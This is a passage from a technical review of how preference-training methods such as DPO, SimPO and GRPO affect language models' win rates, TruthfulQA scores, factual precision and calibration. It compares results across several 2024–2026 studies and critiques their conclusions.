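A comparison with the SFT model doesn't show whether the preference step helped more when it added more to the win rate. The nine methods that Meng and colleagues applied to one SFT version of Mistral 7B give a cleaner test, because all of them used the same preference data:

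| Method | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 40.4% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 47.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 48.4% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 43.7% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 45.4% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 56.6% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 47.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 53.1% |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 46.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 50.7% |

CPO, SLiC-HF, RRHF and ORPO combine a preference loss with an SFT loss on the preferred answers. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and R-DPO adds a length correction to DPO.

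Every method beat SFT on both win rate and TruthfulQA, but a higher win rate did not always come with a larger gain on TruthfulQA. KTO gained 16 points with a modest win rate, while R-DPO won more comparisons and gained less than 6. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is at most about 1.8 points, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

A rank correlation measures how closely the two orderings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). For these nine methods it is 0.33. With so few methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

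DPO raised Mistral 7B Instruct's win rate from 17.1% to 26.8%, while its TruthfulQA score went from 66.8% to 66.7%. TruthfulQA scores varied little across all nine methods, from 65.3% to 68.5%. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, the methods ranked in nearly the same order on win rate and TruthfulQA, with a correlation of 0.92. SimPO and R-DPO came first and second on both.

That close match did not survive a change of labels. Meng and colleagues had used a small reward model called PairRM to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. They later repeated the experiment with a stronger one, ArmoRM. All nine methods gained in win rate, but TruthfulQA rose for six and fell for three:

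| Method, from Llama 3 8B Instruct | Win rate, PairRM → ArmoRM | TruthfulQA, PairRM → ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% → 48.2% | 59.0% → 56.3% |
| R-DPO | 41.1% → 48.0% | 60.3% → 56.4% |
| KTO | 33.1% → 34.1% | 58.2% → 55.6% |
| RRHF | 31.3% → 37.9% | 53.8% → 59.4% |
| SimPO | 44.7% → 53.7% | 60.7% → 63.9% |

All of these models still scored above the 51.7% they started from. But for DPO, using a reward model that was better at picking winning answers raised the win rate by eight points and lowered the TruthfulQA score by almost three. The correlation across the nine methods fell to 0.51.

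### What the 2026 replications found

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ten existing methods and a new one by training Llama 3 8B and the newer Qwen3 8B with each. The training used UltraFeedback and broadly followed the SimPO recipe. The new method adjusts β during training so that the loss keeps responding to the preference pairs. It had the best win rate on both models, but its TruthfulQA scores were about the same as DPO's, at 52.6% against 53.1% on Llama 3 and 57.5% against 57.4% on Qwen3.

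Adding their results to those of Meng and colleagues gives 67 trained models:

| Starting model | Team | Methods that beat the starting model on TruthfulQA | Rank correlation with win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | Meng and colleagues | 9 of 9 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 6 of 9 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | Meng and colleagues | 9 of 9 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 9 of 9 | 0.92 |
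| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM labels | Meng and colleagues | 9 of 9 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | Qu and colleagues | 10 of 11 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | Qu and colleagues | 10 of 11 | 0.73 |

Sixty-two of the 67 models improved, which is strong evidence that preference training on UltraFeedback prompts usually raises this score. The correlations are mostly positive but vary too much for win rate to be a useful guide to truthfulness.

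The Qwen3 result is the strongest evidence that models with higher win rates give more truthful answers. The correlation between win rate and TruthfulQA score is 0.73, and it rises to 0.98 without R-DPO, the one clear outlier. But all 11 methods scored within four points of each other on TruthfulQA, so win rate would help predict only a small difference.

R-DPO also produced the clearest case of a model winning more comparisons but scoring lower on truthfulness. On Llama 3, Qu and colleagues found that it raised the length-controlled win rate from 6.8% to 19.5%, while the TruthfulQA score fell from 45.5% to 43.7%. Meng and colleagues had applied the same method to the same base model and got a TruthfulQA score of 53.4%. Qu and colleagues' model also lost almost ten points in math, so the training run may have gone badly even though its win rate rose.

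Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, provide a third set of figures for Llama 3. For most methods they did not train new models. They downloaded the ones Meng and colleagues had released and tested them again, with GPT-4.1 as the chat judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate, then the TruthfulQA score:

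| Method, from Llama 3 8B after SFT | Meng and colleagues | Qu and colleagues (new training) | Pang and colleagues (same models, new judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2% / 45.3% | 6.8% / 45.5% | 3.7% / 45.2% |
| KTO | 14.2% / 55.8% | 16.9% / 53.9% | 4.3% / 55.7% |
| DPO | 18.2% / 53.5% | 19.2% / 53.1% | 9.4% / 53.5% |
| SimPO | 22.0% / 59.5% | 19.7% / 58.5% | 6.8% / 59.4% |

The TruthfulQA scores barely differ between teams, which also suggests that the 2026 papers still used the old format rather than the revised one. The win rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4 Turbo ranked SimPO above DPO, but GPT-4.1 reversed that order. KTO kept its ten-point lead over SFT in truthfulness, but with GPT-4.1 as judge it had almost no advantage in length-controlled win rate, and its uncorrected win rate was lower, at 4.0% against SFT's 10.2%.

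Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with clearly different ratings and SFT to nearly tied pairs. It had a higher win rate than DPO on both Llama 3 and Mistral. On TruthfulQA, it scored two points higher than DPO on Llama 3 and one point lower on Mistral.

Arena-Hard results are even less settled. When Qu and colleagues retested the released Llama 3 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, every preference-trained model did worse than SFT. SFT won 26.4% of comparisons, SimPO 20.1% and DPO 16.3%. Pang and colleagues used the same judge and version of the benchmark, but found that SFT won less than 8% while SimPO and DPO each won about 20%. Their SFT figure is closer to the 3.3% that Meng and colleagues originally reported, so a difference in how Qu and colleagues ran the SFT model seems more likely than a change in what judges prefer. Until someone resolves this, even the claim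 that preference-trained models win more comparisons should be reported with the judge and setup used.

### Better TruthfulQA scores without more knowledge

Judging by other test scores, preference training is unlikely to raise TruthfulQA scores by teaching the model new facts. DPO raised Mistral 7B's TruthfulQA score by almost 13 points, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 60.1% to 58.5%. Meng and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed flat or declined slightly across all of their experiments.

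More plausibly, the model already had the information to reject many misconceptions, and training made it more likely to do so. Preference data reward careful answers that correct misconceptions, and on TruthfulQA such answers are usually true. This helps people who ask about popular myths, but it wouldn't help much with questions whose answers the model never learned.

Preference training can raise a model's TruthfulQA score while making it less accurate on other tasks. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO raised TruthfulQA from 51.7% to 60.7% but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 68.7% to 50.7%. DPO caused a similar drop. After users complained about such losses, Meng and colleagues tried different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model. Higher rates improved chat scores but worsened results on GSM8K and MMLU.

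The drop in math accuracy is avoidable. Qu and colleagues found that DPO improved GSM8K on both of their models, from 49.2% to 55.0% on Llama 3 and from 82.2% to 84.5% on Qwen3. Meng and colleagues found that adding an SFT loss to SimPO recovered much of the lost math accuracy, raising GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% in their later experiment. Adding the SFT loss also lowered the win rate from 53.7% to 41.4% and TruthfulQA from 63.9% to 60.5%, so a developer who looked only at TruthfulQA would have rejected the change despite the large gain in math.

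### Factual errors in longer answers

An answer to a short question about a myth makes one main claim, but a biography or a medical explanation may make dozens. Researchers therefore often measure factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a reliable source supports.

Precision can fall even as an answer becomes more informative. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 claims about a scientist and 8 are true. After preference training, it writes 20, of which 15 are true. The reader gets 7 more true claims, but also 5 false ones instead of 2, and precision drops from 80% to 75%. A judge who doesn't check each claim will probably prefer the second answer.

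In the SimPO experiments, Mistral 7B's average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 914 characters after SFT to 1,477 with DPO and 1,868 with SimPO. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for length, but it doesn't measure how many false claims the extra text contains.

In *FLAME* (2024), Sheng-Chieh Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues looked for the sources of such errors before trying to fix them, and found problems in both stages of ordinary training. SFT on facts new to a model can encourage it to invent others. The rewards in the preference stage capture factuality poorly and tend to favor longer, more detailed answers, which encourages further invention.

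Janiak and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. They started from one SFT version of the original LLaMA 7B and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. For three sets of instructions, a judge model decided whether each answer was at least as factual as a reference answer. For summaries of Reddit posts, a separate classifier checked whether the post supported the summary. These are the shares that passed, with the models almost always choosing their most probable next word:

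| Method | Instructions like those in training | AlpacaEval instructions | Harder, sequential instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.1% | 62.0% | 75.8% | 83.0% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 63.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| KTO | 78.3% | 65.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| ORPO | 80.3% | 64.2% | 77.1% | 82.9% |
| PPO | 76.2% or 76.8% | 58.9% or 65.7% | 74.5% or 84.2% | 83.2% |

The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for PPO, so it is unclear whether PPO helped or hurt. DPO and KTO improved most on the sequential instructions, by about seven and eight points. On AlpacaEval instructions, DPO's gain of 1.4 points is small enough to be noise.

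These gains are not direct evidence of better precision, because Janiak and colleagues defined factuality for instructions as accuracy and completeness together. An answer could therefore do better by leaving less out. The DPO model's answers were also wordier. On AlpacaEval instructions, the judge found 53.4% of the SFT model's answers at least as concise as the reference, compared with 31.7% of the DPO model's. The preference stage also included safety examples that the SFT model had never seen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from general preferences.

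The summaries come closer to testing precision, because the classifier checks for unsupported claims. The preference-trained models' pass rates were within half a point of the SFT model's. A difference appeared only when the researchers sampled the models' words more randomly. The SFT model's pass rate then fell to 75.8%, while the others stayed between 80.5% and 81.2%, probably because preference training concentrated probability on fewer possible answers.

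This doesn't necessarily conflict with *FLAME*. A model that summarizes a post can add detail by copying from it. A model that writes a biography from memory may run out of facts, and a reward for more detail then encourages guessing.

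## Does preference training distort a model's internal confidence?

Preference training concentrates probability on fewer possible answers, and those probabilities also measure the model's confidence. Software can use them to decide when to search the web, consult a person or decline to answer. This works only if answers given 95% probability are right about 95% of the time.

Early results suggested that pretraining makes a model well calibrated and that later training damages its calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's RLHF model looked miscalibrated, but raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order, largely fixed the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted calibration before and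 after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training but not after. Later releases left out such plots, so most of the newer evidence comes from open models.

### Why predicting text favors calibration and maximizing reward does not

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trace the problem to the training objectives. To see how the objectives differ, suppose a model can only guess between two answers on many questions, and the likelier answer, A, is right 60% of the time.

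Pretraining penalizes the model by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the text continues with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time, the average penalty for giving A a probability of q is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

This penalty is 0.67 at q = 0.6 and 1.06 at q = 0.92, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. It is lowest at exactly q = 0.6, so it is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. SFT uses the same penalty and should also favor calibration, as long as its examples resemble the questions the model will face. In both cases, the model learns how often people write an answer. When a myth is popular, that differs from how often the answer is true.

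Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the average reward, q · r(A) + (1 − q) · r(B). This is a straight line in q, so if A scores even slightly higher than B, the best choice is q = 1. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model stops the probability from going all the way. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(reward gap/β). With a 60/40 belief, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, and A's new probability is

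0.6 × 7.4 / (0.6 × 7.4 + 0.4) ≈ 0.92.

The model has learned nothing new about which answer is right, so A is still correct 60% of the time, and the model's confidence in A is now 32 points too high.

Better raters would not solve this. Suppose a perfect grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A's average reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, a gap of only 0.2. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the factor is again e² and the model again gives A a probability of 92%. Rewarding correct answers improves accuracy by making the model choose A more often, but nothing in the reward keeps A's probability at 60%.

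### Three objectives on the same data

Xie and colleagues tested this by training three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks. They trained one copy with SFT on correct answers, another with GRPO, and the third with DPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this experiment, a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0.

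On multiple-choice tasks, the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option relative to the others. On math and trivia, they asked the model whether the answer it had given was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data included examples of this self-evaluation.

| Qwen3-4B, average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
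| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did far better than GRPO or DPO. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but these averages don't really support that. ECE fell with both methods, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy, and AUROC got worse only with DPO. The starting model's developer had also already trained it with GRPO. The experiment therefore shows that more reward training failed to fix an overconfident model, but it provides little evidence about how the overconfidence first arose.

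The trivia results show the mechanism more clearly. The researchers sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. In the SFT model, a group that was right 44% of the time had an average confidence of 46%, and a group that was right 64% of the time averaged 64%. In the GRPO model, a group that was right 44% of the time had an average confidence of 1%, and the next group, which was right 67% of the time, averaged 96%.

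The straight-line reward should produce this jump. A model that earns a point for each correct verdict on its own answers does best by always giving the likelier verdict, so it should switch from almost never saying "Yes" to almost always saying it at around 50% accuracy. This makes it overconfident above that point and too doubtful below it. An average ECE doesn't show that the errors run in both directions.

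This test favored SFT because the examples came from the same benchmarks as the test questions and included correct verdicts on the model's own answers. The DPO pairs also differed from ordinary preference data, because the preferred answer was always correct and the rejected one was a random wrong option or, for math and trivia answers, an empty reply. The experiment therefore compares the training objectives without the biases of real raters.

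### Confident errors in released models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of ordinary post-training by comparing five base models with the chat models built from them. They used 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. PopQA's questions are about entities in Wikidata, many of them obscure, and TriviaQA's were written by trivia enthusiasts. Every model gave its most probable answer, and a program checked whether the answer contained an accepted name.

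The study measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.88, 0.99 and 0.99, this is (0.88 × 0.99 × 0.99)^(1/3) ≈ 0.95. The study focused mainly on wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%, since a system that filters out low-confidence answers would let these through.

The third column below, worked out from their counts, gives the share of answers at this confidence that were right:

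| Model | Errors at 95% confidence or above, base → chat | Share right at that confidence, base → chat | ECE, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

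Confident errors increased 10- to 35-fold. In one, a chat model said with 99% confidence that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*, and in another, Qwen3-8B said that Saskatoon is the capital of Saskatchewan.

The multipliers make the change in reliability look larger than it is, partly because the base models made so few confident errors. The chat models also gave many more high-confidence answers, including correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B went from 1,444 answers above the threshold to 5,592, and 89% of those 5,592 were right. Filtering by the Llama chat model's confidence would still be useful, though less reliable than the threshold implies. With Qwen3-8B, about a quarter of the answers that passed the filter would be wrong.

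The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is higher than the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens at 0.95 each pass the threshold with a joint probability of only 86%. The paper also gives conflicting accuracy figures. In the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy falls from 55% to 46% after post-training, but the separate results for PopQA and TriviaQA imply a rise from 39% to 51%. Confident errors increase sharply in both sets of figures, so the direction of the change looks reliable.

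String matching could have marked correct answers wrong if the chat models added extra words or used unlisted names. To check, two annotators reviewed 500 of the confident errors, 100 from each model family, and confirmed 493 as real mistakes, so faulty scoring can't explain the confident errors. But the annotators didn't review answers below 95% confidence, which also count toward ECE, so scoring could still account for part of the rise in ECE.

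### How much comes from the chat format?

A chatbot receives each question inside a template that marks which text is the user's and which is its own. The template itself might make a model more confident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's.

Huang and colleagues therefore ran three chat models again without the template, giving them only the question and "A:" to complete. These are the numbers of errors with at least 95% confidence:

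| Model | Base | Chat model, with template | Chat model, without template | Share of the rise that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

In Huang and colleagues' counts, removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral and most of it for the other two models. This contradicts their claim that the changes to the models' weights account for the vast majority of the increase. The weight changes clearly matter, though, because without the template the chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

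Even this split is rough, because the base models saw an instruction to answer concisely and two solved examples, while the chat models without a template saw neither. Those examples may also have affected confidence. The counts also vary between tests. Qwen3-8B with its template made 924 confident errors here and 1,768 in the main comparison, which changes its multiplier from 35 to 10.

### What each training stage adds

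Tülu 3, which its developers released after each stage, makes it possible to separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training. Its last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct or follows instructions. Huang and colleagues tested all four versions on the same questions:

| Tülu 3 8B | Errors at 95% confidence or above | Share right at that confidence | Entropy of the first token |
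|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length explains little of the change.

DPO added 363 confident errors, 46% of the total increase, while RLVR added 29% and SFT 25%. The same DPO step nearly tripled Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, so in this case a large gain in win rate came with more than twice as many confident errors.

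In the other columns, SFT looks just as important. It lowered the share of confident answers that were correct by four points, about as much as DPO did, and it caused the largest drop in entropy. These results don't fit a simple division in which SFT improves calibration and preference training worsens it. The SFT examples for a chatbot are good answers to all kinds of requests, and they may contain little information about how often the model itself would get an obscure fact right, whereas Xie's SFT data did contain that information.

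RLVR uses no human preferences, and the increase after it is what we would expect from the example of the perfect grader.

A second chain of models, based on Mistral 7B and ending in the chatbot Zephyr, is harder to interpret. The base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT model 13, and the DPO model 655. The fiftyfold increase from SFT to DPO mostly reflects a change in writing style. The average answer grew from about 3 tokens in the base model to around 10 after SFT and 30 or 40 after DPO. In a full sentence, there are many acceptable ways to phrase the same fact, which lowers the model's average token probability even when its confidence in the fact itself is high. With the threshold lowered to 80%, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 versus 1,341).

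### Does DPO ever stop pushing?

Huang and colleagues argue that DPO leads to overconfidence because its loss has no natural stopping point. Let Δ be the difference h(w) − h(l), meaning how much further training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability than the rejected one's. The loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope is

−β · σ(−βΔ).

The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. With β fixed, the push toward a wider gap is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.5 at βΔ = 0 to 0.12 at βΔ = 2 and 0.007 at βΔ = 5.

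Disagreement among raters could stop βΔ from growing without limit. If the same pair appeared ten times and raters chose the first answer six times, the loss would be lowest at βΔ = log(6/4) ≈ 0.41. But in most datasets each pair appears once with one label, so the loss treats a close choice the same as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues also consider a fact that the reference model hasn't learned, where both answers start with similar, very low probabilities. They argue that training then has to widen the gap by sharpening the model's output until its top choice is far more probable than any alternative.

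This last step doesn't follow from the mathematics. Δ compares the two answers in a training pair, while overconfidence depends on the gap between the model's top choice and all the others. A model could satisfy DPO by making the rejected answer extremely rare, for example by giving it a probability of 0.001%, the preferred answer 30% and some third answer nearly 70%. The loss for a single SFT example also keeps falling until the model gives that example a probability of 1. The researchers reply that human writers phrase things in many ways, which keeps SFT from reaching that point. Experiments are therefore needed to show how far DPO sharpens a model.

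In their own experiments, a small amount of DPO had little effect on the number of confident errors. Mistral 7B Instruct made 1,615 before training. After one epoch (one pass through the data) on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, it made 1,641 in one run and 1,630 in another. As expected, a higher penalty weight led to fewer errors, with 1,701 at β = 0.05 and 1,595 at β = 0.2, slightly fewer than before training. SimPO produced 1,687. The largest increase came from switching the data to Anthropic's HH conversations, which gave 1,718.

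Longer training did much more damage. After eight epochs on the same UltraFeedback pairs, confident errors reached 2,409 and accuracy had fallen to 43.8%, from 47.6% after the first epoch. After ten epochs, confident errors had dropped back to 2,137, but accuracy had fallen further.

Developers normally train for far fewer than ten epochs, but on far more than 3,000 pairs. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports that Zephyr's DPO stage made one pass through about 60,000 pairs, twice as many training examples as ten epochs on 3,000 pairs. The small effect of one epoch on 3,000 pairs is therefore weak evidence that ordinary DPO is harmless. The large effect of ten epochs is also a poor guide, because repeating the same pairs encourages a model to memorize them.

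Qwen3-8B is a clearer exception. Under DPO, the gap between its two highest-scoring first tokens showed no runaway growth, and capping the training gap, the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, made almost no difference. A loss without a stopping point therefore does not always produce a runaway increase in confidence. They attribute the Qwen3-8B result to the model's high initial entropy.

### Preference collapse and the limits of the temperature fix

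Overconfidence about facts may be a side effect of overconfidence about preferences. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, build on earlier work on "preference collapse". This occurs when a model favors the preferred answer more strongly than people do:

π(w | x) / (π(w | x) + π(l | x)) > P(w preferred to l).

If 70% of people prefer one of two answers but the model gives that answer 99% of the probability the two share, the model's preference has collapsed. Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

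They measured four open models after DPO or RLHF on questions from three exam collections and found ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20. They also tested the temperature fix. For each model, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions, then applied it to the test questions and to ARC-Challenge, a science exam from outside those collections:

| Model | ECE on the three exams, before → after | ECE on ARC-Challenge, before → after |
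|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

Changing the temperature removed 42% to 60% of the error on the original exams. On ARC-Challenge it removed as much as 74% for Vicuna but only about 12% for Olmo 2. So the 2022 fix still helps, but it removes less of the error than the early result suggested and doesn't always carry over to new questions.

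The 60/40 example shows why one temperature may not be enough. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, and a constant of about 5.9 brings the inflated 92% back down to 60%. If the model was rightly 90% confident on another question, the same reward gap raises its confidence to 98.5%, and the same temperature then lowers it to 67%. A single temperature can fully restore the original confidence only if training multiplied the log odds by the same factor on every question, which is unlikely when rewards depend on tone or length.

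Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration after alignment a universal issue, but they chose these four models partly because they were badly calibrated. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which showed "decent calibration" in their tests. They don't make clear whether this was the base or the chat model, and a well-calibrated base model would be no surprise. If it was the chat model, the result contrasts with the ECE of 0.262 that Huang and colleagues found for it on short-answer questions. But a model could be well calibrated when picking one of four letters and overconfident when recalling an obscure name.

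### When every sample gives the same answer

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, but it fails if training has made the model give the same answer every time even when it is wrong.

Liu, an independent researcher, drew ten answers from each model to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the chat version. The figure was only 5.5% for the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct, so the effect differs greatly between models.

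The two chains with released stages show smaller effects:

| Share of questions with ten similar answers | Base | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. However, Zephyr collapsed on only three of the 200 questions after SFT and eight after DPO. The average number of groups per question, a less extreme measure of variety, fell from 9.3 to 8.6 with SFT and then to 8.0 with DPO. By that measure, the two stages reduced variety about equally.

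The share also depends on the limit on answer length. In a smaller test of 50 questions, the share for Qwen3-14B's chat version fell from 32% to 8% when the limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, because longer answers have more room to differ in wording. The effect remained at the higher limit, but the 28.5% figure applies to very short answers.

Tülu 3's answers kept almost all of their variety in this study, but its confident errors rose from 63 to 852 in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, and answers to TruthfulQA can vary in wording while agreeing on the facts. Even so, a model that gives varied answers may still have poorly calibrated token probabilities.

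Resampling rarely helps when a model is confident and wrong. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each confident error by two chat models, at a temperature of 0.7. Mistral 7B repeated the same wrong answer 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72% of the time. The correct answer appeared in at most about 7% of samples. Agreement between samples was almost useless for separating confident errors from confident correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen3.

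### How much information survives

The models' probabilities still contained some useful information. Among answers above 95% confidence, small differences in probability separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7B and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. Liu found something similar on TruthfulQA when all ten of Qwen3-14B's answers fell into one group. Agreement between the answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance, while token entropy reached 0.60.

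These signals are too weak to filter answers well. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident fifth of the answers above 95%, accuracy among the rest rose only from 75% to 78% for Mistral and from 74% to 79% for Qwen3-8B.

The models' internal activations contained more information about correctness than their output probabilities did. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a confident answer was right. Near the last layer of Mistral 7B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 before additional DPO and 0.80 after ten epochs. Over the same training, the model's accuracy dropped by almost five points and its confident errors rose by about a third. DPO made the output probabilities a worse guide to correctness, but the activations kept most of the information about which answers were right.

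## Do preference-trained models claim more certainty than they should?

Chatbot users see a model's confidence only in what it writes, whether that is a number ("80%"), a hedge ("I think"), or an unqualified statement. Preference training can change this stated confidence without changing the model's token probabilities in the same way.

### Why the words and the probabilities can disagree

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 92% when A is right only 60% of the time. If a user asks how sure it is, the number it writes is new text with its own probabilities. If the model has learned that it often gets this kind of question wrong, "60%" may be its most likely reply. Sharpening its output then only makes it write "60%" more consistently, which does no harm. Stated confidence becomes inaccurate when training favors particular numbers, for example because raters like to read "95%".

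Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence was often the better of the two. They tested five chat models on trivia, science questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. Most of the models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer. They compared this with the probabilities the models stated. These are the ECEs for two of the models:

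| Model and test | Agreement among samples | One guess, stated probability | Four guesses, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

On SciQ and TruthfulQA, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses instead of one. The researchers compare this to a psychology finding that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. With a single guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than its sampled confidence on two of the three tests. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that later evaluations found systematic overconfidence, large effects of prompt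 wording and no method of asking that always works best.

Tian and colleagues found that, after RLHF, models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their sampled confidence. They did not measure stated confidence before RLHF, so they could not tell whether RLHF had made it worse.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 554 placement decisions that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task, of which 53% were correct. The model's token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, while its stated confidence averaged 55%. Asking the model for its confidence therefore brought the average close to its actual accuracy, but the two measures separated correct decisions from incorrect ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.644 and 0.648.

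Base models, by contrast, often have better calibrated token probabilities than stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU before and after post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.103 when they read its confidence from token probabilities and 0.521 when they asked for a percentage. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.057 and 0.173.

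When giving percentages, each model had to rate all four options separately, so a model that always answered "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75. Post-training moved all six models' ECE closer to that value. Gemma 3 27B's rose from 0.521 to 0.677 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.173 to 0.414. These changes combine the effects of SFT and preference training.

### How rising accuracy can hide rising confidence

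*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after preference training. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a range of scores, while those then trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave scores near the top.

The researchers then ran PPO themselves on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested the models on six tasks. Their results only partly support their claim that PPO made calibration worse, with higher ECE and lower AUROC. When the models answered without reasoning first, PPO raised Mistral's ECE slightly on five of the six tasks but lowered Llama's on four. AUROC fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, usually by very little.

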